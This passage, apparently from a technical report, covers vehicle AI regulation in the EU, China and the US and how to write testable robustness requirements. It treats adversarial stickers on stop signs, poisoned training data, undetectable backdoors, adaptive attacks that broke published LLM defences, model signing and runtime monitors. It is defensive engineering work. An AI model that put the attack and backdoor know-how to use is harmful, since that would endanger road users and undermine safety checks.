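The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, leaves this arrangement in place. It postpones the rules for high-risk systems in products to 2 August 2028. The delay matters less for cars, because Article 15 would not have applied to them directly anyway. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, also expects little immediate effect on vehicles that already need approval.

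A new Article 60a lets EU countries allow manufacturers to test AI systems for vehicles in real-world conditions, to check whether they meet Articles 8 to 15. The manufacturer must agree a test plan with the authority. A carmaker could therefore check its recogniser against Article 15 before any vehicle rule requires it to.

The amendments also clarify that an AI system used only for convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A voice assistant that plays music should fall outside the definition, but one that can change the car's speed probably falls within it.

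The EU AI Act can apply in full to systems outside the car. Annex III lists safety components used to manage road traffic as high-risk, so they must meet Article 15 from 2 December 2027. If a learned model controls traffic lights for safety purposes, its developer will have to consider false data from passing cars. The same false data could also reach a car whose model Article 15 does not cover.

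### Duties for vehicle data

The AI Act does not change the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which makes no exception for vehicles. The GDPR applies to any recorded data that someone can link to a person, including the positions of a privately owned car. A company needs a legal basis for using such data, may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose and must delete the data when it no longer needs it. It must also secure the data and be able to show that it complies.

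The company has to assess the effects on people before it processes data in a way that is likely to put them at high risk. If data leaks, the company normally has 72 hours after learning of it to inform the authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk. Evidence that the company meets these duties includes records of processing, deletion rules, access controls and the impact assessment.

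The GDPR does not cover data that cannot identify anyone, but when judging this, a company has to consider every means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. Trajectories without names will usually still identify people, as the mobile-phone data showed. The GDPR does not prescribe differential privacy or a value of ε, so a developer that uses differential privacy still has to explain why its setting protects people well enough.

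Privacy and security duties can conflict. Regulation 155 requires data that help investigators analyse attacks, and the most useful data after an unexplained stop may be camera recordings that show passers-by and reveal the driver's route. The regulation also requires monitoring to respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, particularly regarding consent. A manufacturer could reduce the conflict by keeping only recordings from the seconds around the event, restricting access to them and setting a deletion date.

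### Testing the car or restricting the supplier

China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a cybersecurity management system, but it also sets technical requirements and test methods for external connections, communication, software updates and stored data. These tests can show that a car rejects a tampered update, but they do not measure how well its sign recogniser handles a road sign altered with a sticker.

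A separate Chinese standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Level 3 automated driving, in which a person must take over on request, and Level 4, in which nobody needs to take over within the operational design domain. China published it on 30 July 2026 and will apply it to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the person fails to take over, the car must bring itself to a minimal-risk state. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that China's representative at the UN said the national rules build on the global draft but are more detailed.

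The US Connected Vehicle Rule bars manufacturers that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, as well as vehicles that use covered software from such companies. The stated concern is that these companies might have to share data or allow remote access to vehicles in the United States. A company can ask the Commerce Department for authorisation to sell its cars anyway.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department refused Polestar authorisation to sell cars from model year 2027 onwards. The Chinese carmaker Geely and its chairman own most of Polestar (Isidore, 2026, *Polestar says the Commerce Department is banning US sales of its cars*, CNN). None of the cars Polestar sells in the United States are built in China, and one model is built in South Carolina. Geely also owns Volvo, which received a waiver in May.

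Polestar did not appeal, and by late August it said it had still received no explanation. According to Kothari in *Polestar Still Has No Idea Why The U.S. Kicked It Out*, the company argued that its Polestar 3 was essentially the same car as the Volvo EX90 and used the same software. If that is correct, different driving software is unlikely to explain why Volvo received permission and Polestar did not. But this is Polestar's own account, and the department may have considered other differences, such as who controls each company or has access to its data.

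Restricting suppliers has some technical justification. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that inspection cannot always find a backdoor planted by a dishonest trainer, so it makes sense to ask who trained the model. The rule also protects against a later update from a hostile supplier, which testing the current software cannot do.

The restriction can reduce the risk from a disloyal supplier, but it does not address the quality of the models still allowed. An American company can train a recogniser on poisoned images or leave its cloud storage open, and a sticker can fool a recogniser regardless of who owns the carmaker. The rule also gives buyers no information about the cars that stay on the market. Authorities therefore need separate evidence of integrity and robustness.

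### Process rules or numerical tests

Regulation 155 and the new automated driving rules mainly cover how a manufacturer works and how it justifies its claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UNECE's vehicle forum was told that the driving rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Critics would prefer every car to take the same test and meet the same minimum score.

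One reason to regulate the process is that models can change faster than rules. The global rules took about ten years to complete, according to Sidley, while a manufacturer may replace its model several times a year. A test written for today's object detectors might not work on a system that turns camera images directly into a driving path. Siddartha Khastgir, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomes the new regulation partly because it does not depend on a particular technology or use.

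Published tests can also reward developers for preparing models only for known attacks. Suppose a law required sign-recognition models to read 95 per cent of 1,000 published altered signs correctly. Developers would add similar signs to their training data, and most models would soon pass. Their scores would show that the old stickers no longer fool them, but an attacker would design a new one.

Under process rules, a manufacturer can carry out every step and still produce a poor model. The manufacturer also writes its own safety case and chooses much of the evidence. Two authorities may judge the same safety case differently, and a manufacturer could apply to the more lenient one, because other countries recognise its approval. A shared test with a fixed score would reveal such differences and let outsiders compare cars.

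Reactions to the new rules reflect this disagreement. In *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, Holzer calls the requirements for driving skill "manageable". The FIA, the international motoring federation, supports the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but regards them as a beginning, not definitive proof that the technology works.

The better choice depends on whether the hazard adapts. A fixed minimum score for recognising signs in heavy rain stays useful for years because rain does not change in response to a test. Because attackers adapt, a test using a fixed set of altered signs should only be a minimum. The authority also needs independent testers who know the defence and can try new attacks, and a safety case that covers what happens when an attack succeeds.

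The EU's regulation on automated driving systems combines performance requirements and tests with a duty to document safety over the system's whole life. The EU added this duty because the systems are so complex. A safety case still needs numbers, including the perturbation budget and the number of trials behind any claim of robustness.

Approval authorities may already use some numerical requirements that are not public. Regulation 155 requires each authority to share the minimum performance levels it uses with the others through a secure UN database, and lets them comment. This should make it harder for a manufacturer to find a lenient authority. If the authorities also published these levels, researchers could check whether the levels cover attacks on learned models.

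## How to write a requirement that can be tested

A safety case needs numbers that somebody can check. The requirement "the model shall be robust" has no numbers, and it doesn't specify who might alter the input, how much they can change, what counts as a failure or how confident the tester must be. One engineer could test the sign recogniser in light rain and another with stickers on the signs, and both could report that it passed.

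Engineers are more precise about ordinary vehicle electronics. *Reasoning-supported Robustness Validation of Automotive E/E Components* (2026) defines robustness validation as demonstrating that a product works with sufficient margin under specified environmental conditions. A learned model also needs a definition of the right answer, because a recogniser that returned "stop sign" for every image would be perfectly stable but useless. *RBT4DNN* (2025) points out that most research on testing neural networks has nevertheless focused on whether the output stays stable when the input changes.

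*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing a performance requirement and attaching the conditions under which it must hold. In the paper's example, a car's detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing 50 metres away, in their correct positions, under a listed set of conditions. The conditions come from a table of camera problems such as dirt, scratches and misalignment. The table also includes malicious attacks, but only as present or absent. A tester needs more detail about attacks because an attacker, unlike a scratch, adapts to the model.

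### From the hazard to the numbers

For the sign recogniser, the hazard is that the car crosses a junction without stopping and hits someone. A misread sign is one possible cause, but it does no harm if the car stops anyway.

The hazard also determines how often the recogniser may fail. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives this limit for an aircraft system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs while they taxi. The safety assessment allows missed signs to cause a lost warning in 4 of 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 because an aircraft is assumed to meet two such signs per flight. The assessment rated a lost warning as a minor failure because pilots also look for the signs themselves. A car with nobody in charge lacks this backup and would need a stricter limit.

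The aircraft system decides from 12 consecutive images, so it does not have to find the sign in every one. It must collect these images early enough for the pilot to react. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres a second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. If the camera can detect the sign from 85 metres, that leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to collect the images.

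The same calculation works for a car. From 50 km/h, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared stops it in 32 metres. If the sign is visible from 50 metres, the car has 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to detect it.

The attacker in this example is a stranger who can put flat stickers of any colour on up to a tenth of the sign. The stranger cannot reach the car's software but could buy the same model of car, so the tester should assume white-box access to the recogniser. Removing the sign exceeds this limit, and no recogniser can prevent it, so the car needs a map or a cautious rule for junctions where the sign is missing.

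With an operational design domain, an allowed failure rate and a fallback, the requirement becomes:

> The car shall stop before the line in more than 99 per cent of approaches to a stop sign that is visible from 50 metres. The tester shall show this with 95 per cent confidence. The requirement applies on streets with a limit of up to 50 km/h, by day and night and in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. It also applies if an attacker who knows the recogniser's parameters has put flat stickers on up to a tenth of the sign. If the recogniser and the map disagree, the car shall slow down enough to stop for crossing traffic.

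The 1 per cent failure rate keeps the arithmetic simple but is much too high for real traffic. If 1,000 of these cars passed an altered sign each day, about ten could fail to stop.

A car that stopped at every junction would meet this requirement, so a second one has to limit unnecessary stops. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) reports this problem in lidar detectors that reject their own uncertain detections. Some of the rejection thresholds still kept wrong detections within the limit under new conditions, but they also rejected most of the correct ones.

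Much of this procedure is established practice. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving AI safety requirements from the intended function, the range of inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. The sticker budget and the decision to count whole approaches under attack come from the experiments on altered signs.

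### 299 approaches without a failure

If the car's true failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance that it passes n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ. The tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07

The test therefore requires 299 approaches without a failure. For a failure rate of 2 in 10,000, as in the aircraft example, it requires 14,978. The same bound limited what three runs could show about production cars.

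The trials have to be independent. A camera that records 30 images a second delivers 299 images in about ten seconds, but they all show the same approach and count as one trial. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of single lidar scans, neither KITTI nor nuScenes contained enough recordings to support any of the limits they had set.

The trials also have to represent the operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) warns that existing test cases often do not match the conditions a system will meet in use. Even a representative sample can leave a weakness undetected. If 30 of the 299 approaches took place in rain, the failure rate in rain could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. Patel and Jung conclude that a target met under one condition counts as evidence for another condition only after the system has been tested in it. Testing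 separate claims for dry days, dry nights, wet days and wet nights would take 4 × 299 = 1,196 approaches. Testing the 252 situations derived from Shahbeigi and colleagues' table of camera problems would take more than 75,000 approaches.

A car that meets the requirement can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, it has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 299 trials. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. A developer should therefore aim for a failure rate well below the limit or plan a larger test that allows some failures.

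A test that allows one failure takes 473 approaches, and the tester has to choose this plan in advance. If the tester instead plans 299 approaches, sees one failure and only then adds another 174, a car that fails 1 per cent of the time has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows how much the response to a failure depends on the assessor's initial beliefs. One of the assessors it models loses all confidence after a single failure, and no number of later successes restores it. If the developer changes the model after a failure, the count of successes starts again because the earlier ones belong to a different model.

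### Testing against someone who chooses the worst case

The 299 trials measure an average failure rate, but an attacker can look for the worst case. Suppose one sticker design in 200 always makes the car miss the sign and the others never do. If the tester picks designs at random, the true failure rate is 0.5 per cent. The claim of "under 1 per cent" is then correct, but an attacker who finds that one design succeeds every time.

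Let F(a, x) be 1 if attack a makes the car fail on approach x, and 0 if it doesn't. The two quantities are:

average vulnerability: the average over x of [ the average over a of F(a, x) ]

worst-case vulnerability: the average over x of [ the maximum over a of F(a, x) ]

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the second quantity for language models, but the definition applies to any model. The maximum is inside the average because the attacker can design a different sticker for every junction. The first quantity is never larger than the second and can be far smaller.

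In an adaptive test, the testers receive the model and a description of its defences, then spend an agreed amount of effort, such as 20 working days and a million queries, looking for the most harmful sticker the requirement allows. They repeat the search for several junctions, then print the most harmful designs and run 299 new junction approaches with them. If the car stops every time, its failure rate against those designs is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

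Testers cannot state a level of confidence that they have found every design that would fool the model. Only a robustness certificate covers every change within a stated range, and current certificates cover changes far smaller than a sticker. Testers should therefore report how much effort they put into the search, so that readers can judge whether a determined attacker would do better.

Developers' own tests are weak evidence that a defence is robust. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 published defences for language models by adapting its attacks to each one. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a classifier defence that proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks, then presents a simple attack on the version meant to fix that weakness.

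### Requirements for six parts of the system

The table extends this approach to the rest of the vehicle and its data. "Established" means a law, standard, specification or published industry practice already includes the measure. "Derived" means the measure follows from the experiments described earlier and still needs wider agreement.

| Area | Control | Evidence that it works | Known limit | Status |
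|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Record who supplied and labelled each item; inspect a sample from every supplier | Inspectors find wrong items that a colleague has planted in a trial delivery | They may not recognise a poisoned item when they see it | Records established; planted items derived |
| Model files | Sign the files and verify them before loading | The car rejects a file with one changed bit, a withdrawn version and a file signed with a withdrawn key | A model trained on poisoned data can have a valid signature | Established |
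| Sensor input | Limit failures of the vehicle function within a stated budget | 299 approaches without a failure, using the worst stickers found; ordinary accuracy for the same version | Undiscovered attacks and untested conditions | Sample size established; search before counting derived |
| Data from other vehicles | Allow an unconfirmed report to slow the car but not to make it brake hard or change lanes | Rates of accepted false reports and of wrongly excluded honest cars, including for shifts of half a metre | Nobody can confirm an object that only one car detects | Derived |
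| Personal data | Delete recordings that have served their purpose; limit what models and updates reveal | A search of storage and backups finds no expired trips; membership attacks find few people at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent | Better attacks may find more; recordings not yet deleted can leak | Deletion established; attack test derived |
| Continued operation | Provide a fallback that needs no connection; limit how many cars one fault can stop | Cars reach a safe place after testers block a camera, cut the connection or shut down a server | Tests cover few combinations of faults | Fallback established; fleet limit derived |

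### Records, hashes and signatures

A record of origin lists the data, software and pretrained networks that went into a model and names who vouches for each. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, divides the claims in such a record into three kinds. An integrity claim identifies the exact files that make up a model, and a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it. A property claim covers anything else, such as the model's score on a test.

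These records are most useful after something has gone wrong. If a manufacturer discovers that an image company's collection contains 200 poisoned stop signs, it can look up every model trained on that collection instead of having to suspect all its models.

The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single parameter in the model changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and the car verifies the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the file since it was signed, its hash no longer matches the signed one.

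Models usually consist of several files, including the parameters and the configuration. CoSAI recommends signing a single list of all their hashes. If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine an old configuration with new parameters, and each file would still pass its own check. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has published a common format for model signatures. The practice is recent. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's signing software in April 2025.

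An insider can tamper with a model after training but before the developer signs it, so CoSAI advises signing as early as possible and verifying just before the model is loaded. Verified start-up extends this check to the software around the model. Fixed code in a chip verifies the first program, which verifies the operating system, which verifies the model. These checks cover the stored files but not the memory, so they will not detect an attacker changing the parameters while the car is running.

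A signature shows only that a file has not changed since somebody signed it, so a recogniser trained on the 200 poisoned signs would still pass every signature check. Similarly, a signature on a test score shows only who reported the score. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance or robustness.

### Updates and the way back

Uptane, a security standard for vehicle updates, divides signing between several roles with the aim of "compromise resilience". One role signs the hashes and sizes of the update files, and another signs information about whether anything new is available. Each role can have its own key, so an attacker who steals one key gains only part of the control needed to install a false update.

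A staged update goes to a small part of the fleet first. Suppose 1,000 cars receive a new recogniser that misses one stop sign in 10,000, and each car approaches ten stop signs a day. The chance of at least one miss is 63 per cent on the first day and 95 per cent within three days. If somebody notices and reports the miss, the manufacturer can stop the update before it reaches the other cars. A backdoor will cause no misses at this stage unless its trigger appears.

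If a new version is faulty, cars need to be able to return to the previous one. Automotive Grade Linux's *Update (Over The Air)* describes a system that keeps both the current and previous versions on the device for this purpose. But an attacker could use the same function to reinstall an old version that has a known weakness and still carries a valid signature. Uptane's deployment guidance includes advice on preventing such rollback attacks. One solution is for the manufacturer to maintain a signed list of the only versions the car may return to, and to remove a version when someone discovers a serious flaw in it.

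### Checks while the car is driving

Plausibility checks compare the model's output with simple facts. A stop sign cannot disappear as the car gets closer, and its size in the image has to fit its distance. These checks take little computing time, but a well-made sticker can pass them because it produces the same wrong reading from one image to the next. Checks on other vehicles' reports also need a limit on how many cars they wrongly exclude, as the trust-poisoning experiment showed.

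A second kind of check detects unfamiliar input. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to explain what "unfamiliar" can mean. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the data cover well, and a monitor that checks only the image is unlikely to flag that sign.

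In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured how well three monitors work with a model that finds runways in images. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position is within the operational design domain. The second compares image properties such as brightness with those of the training images, and the third examines values inside the network. The last column of the table is calculated from their results on 2,212 synthetic images.

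| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught half of the errors by rejecting 40.8 per cent of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. The third monitor alone improved the model's results on the accepted images almost as much as all three did, while rejecting a quarter as many images. The comparison is a little unfair to the first monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the domain even when the model gets them right. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

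The monitor of image properties did better when the researchers degraded the images. It rejected every image with the strongest noise, on which the model failed 82 per cent of the time. But it caught less than a sixth of the errors on images with a moderate frosted blur. None of these tests included adversarial examples, which Dario and colleagues count among the errors that can occur on familiar-looking input.

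An independent, simpler channel can keep the car safe when the main model fails. In Aslam, Habib and colleagues' *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), several different perception models vote, and the system excludes any that disagree strongly with the rest. If a monitor detects an unfamiliar object, the car switches to a program without learned parameters. It groups lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. The program cannot read a stop sign, so the requirement for the sign recogniser relies on a map and a lower speed instead. The switch needs its own test, because the fallback may start too late even if the monitor raises the alarm correctly.

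Independent channels also reduce the amount of testing. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In one simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To allow for luck, the engineers estimate each failure rate as

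(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

The estimated failure rates of the three sensors are about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors fail together about 1.1 times in 100,000. Without this knowledge, testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If one cause, such as packed snow, blinded all three sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the combined failure rate would be about ten times the estimate. An attacker will look for such a cause, so the tester has to try attacks on several sensors at once before claiming the hundredfold saving.

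### When a safe stop blocks the city

If no channel is reliable enough, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which usually means stopping. But a stopped fleet is itself a hazard, as when at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan. A requirement that considers only one car makes this outcome more likely, because it favours stopping at the first sign of doubt.

Remote help has limited capacity when many cars stop at once. Aslam and colleagues' design includes a control centre where a person can change a car's settings or drive it remotely. If there are five operators and each needs three minutes per car, a single stopped car blocks the road for three minutes, but when 100 stop together, the last one blocks it for an hour.

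Werling and colleagues describe a team that analyses every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock. If incidents cluster in one area, preset criteria determine when to switch the function off there. This suits BMW's system, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h with a driver who can take over. In a fleet of empty robotaxis, switching the function off could leave cars blocking the road.

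Robotaxis therefore need a separate fleet requirement. For example, an operator might have to show that no single fault can leave more than ten cars per square kilometre blocking a lane for over five minutes. To meet it, a car could use its simpler channel to drive slowly to the roadside without waiting for a server. However, a car whose perception may be faulty would then keep moving for a little longer. Whether this is safer than stopping in the lane depends on the place, so the safety case should compare both risks for motorways, tunnels and city streets. Staged updates also help, because a fault in a version that runs on 5 per cent of the cars cannot stop the others.

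### Small computers, patchy connections and old cars

A vehicle cannot run every control that a data centre can. At 50 km/h, it travels 1.4 metres during a 100-millisecond check, so testers have to measure the reaction time with all monitors switched on. Verifying a 4-gigabyte model by hashing it at 400 megabytes a second would delay the start by ten seconds. With CoSAI's list of separate hashes, the computer can shorten this delay by processing several files in parallel and skipping those it doesn't use.

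Bandwidth limits the evidence a car can send after an incident. The research vehicles in Aslam and colleagues' project produce about 33 gigabytes of sensor data per kilometre. Ten seconds of driving at 50 km/h would produce 4.6 gigabytes, which would take half an hour to upload at 20 megabits a second. The car therefore needs enough protected storage to keep the recording until it has a good connection. Automotive Grade Linux saves download bandwidth by sending only the differences between two software versions. This may save little with a retrained model, because retraining can change almost every parameter.

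Vehicles can also lose their network connection. *An Empirical Study on the Security of the Uptane Standard* lists network access to the update servers among the standard's preconditions. A car that spends two months offline in an underground garage will miss security updates and any notice that a key has been stolen. The manufacturer has to decide how long automated driving may stay available without contact with the servers. A short limit protects against unpatched flaws but could disable the function for people in remote areas.

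Cars can stay in use for 15 years or more. Industry participants in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) report that security risks evolve faster than the protections against them. A new defence may also need more computing power than an old car has. The requirement should therefore specify how long the manufacturer will supply updates and what happens to the automated function afterwards. The signing keys and the hash function must also be replaceable.

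Every retraining produces a new model, and the 299 successful approaches tested only the old one. Fully retesting 12 versions a year in four combinations of light and weather would take over 14,000 approaches. A developer could run most of them in simulation and repeat a smaller number on the road, after showing that the two give similar results. If a new version changes only the voice assistant, the developer can keep the old evidence by using the hashes to help show that the recogniser and everything it depends on are identical.

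Frequent retesting makes it more likely that an inadequate model will pass by chance. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate models, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The developer should choose one candidate using other data before running the final test. Werling and colleagues also recommend restricting the development team's access to the validation data. If the model changes every month, the testers will also need new signs.
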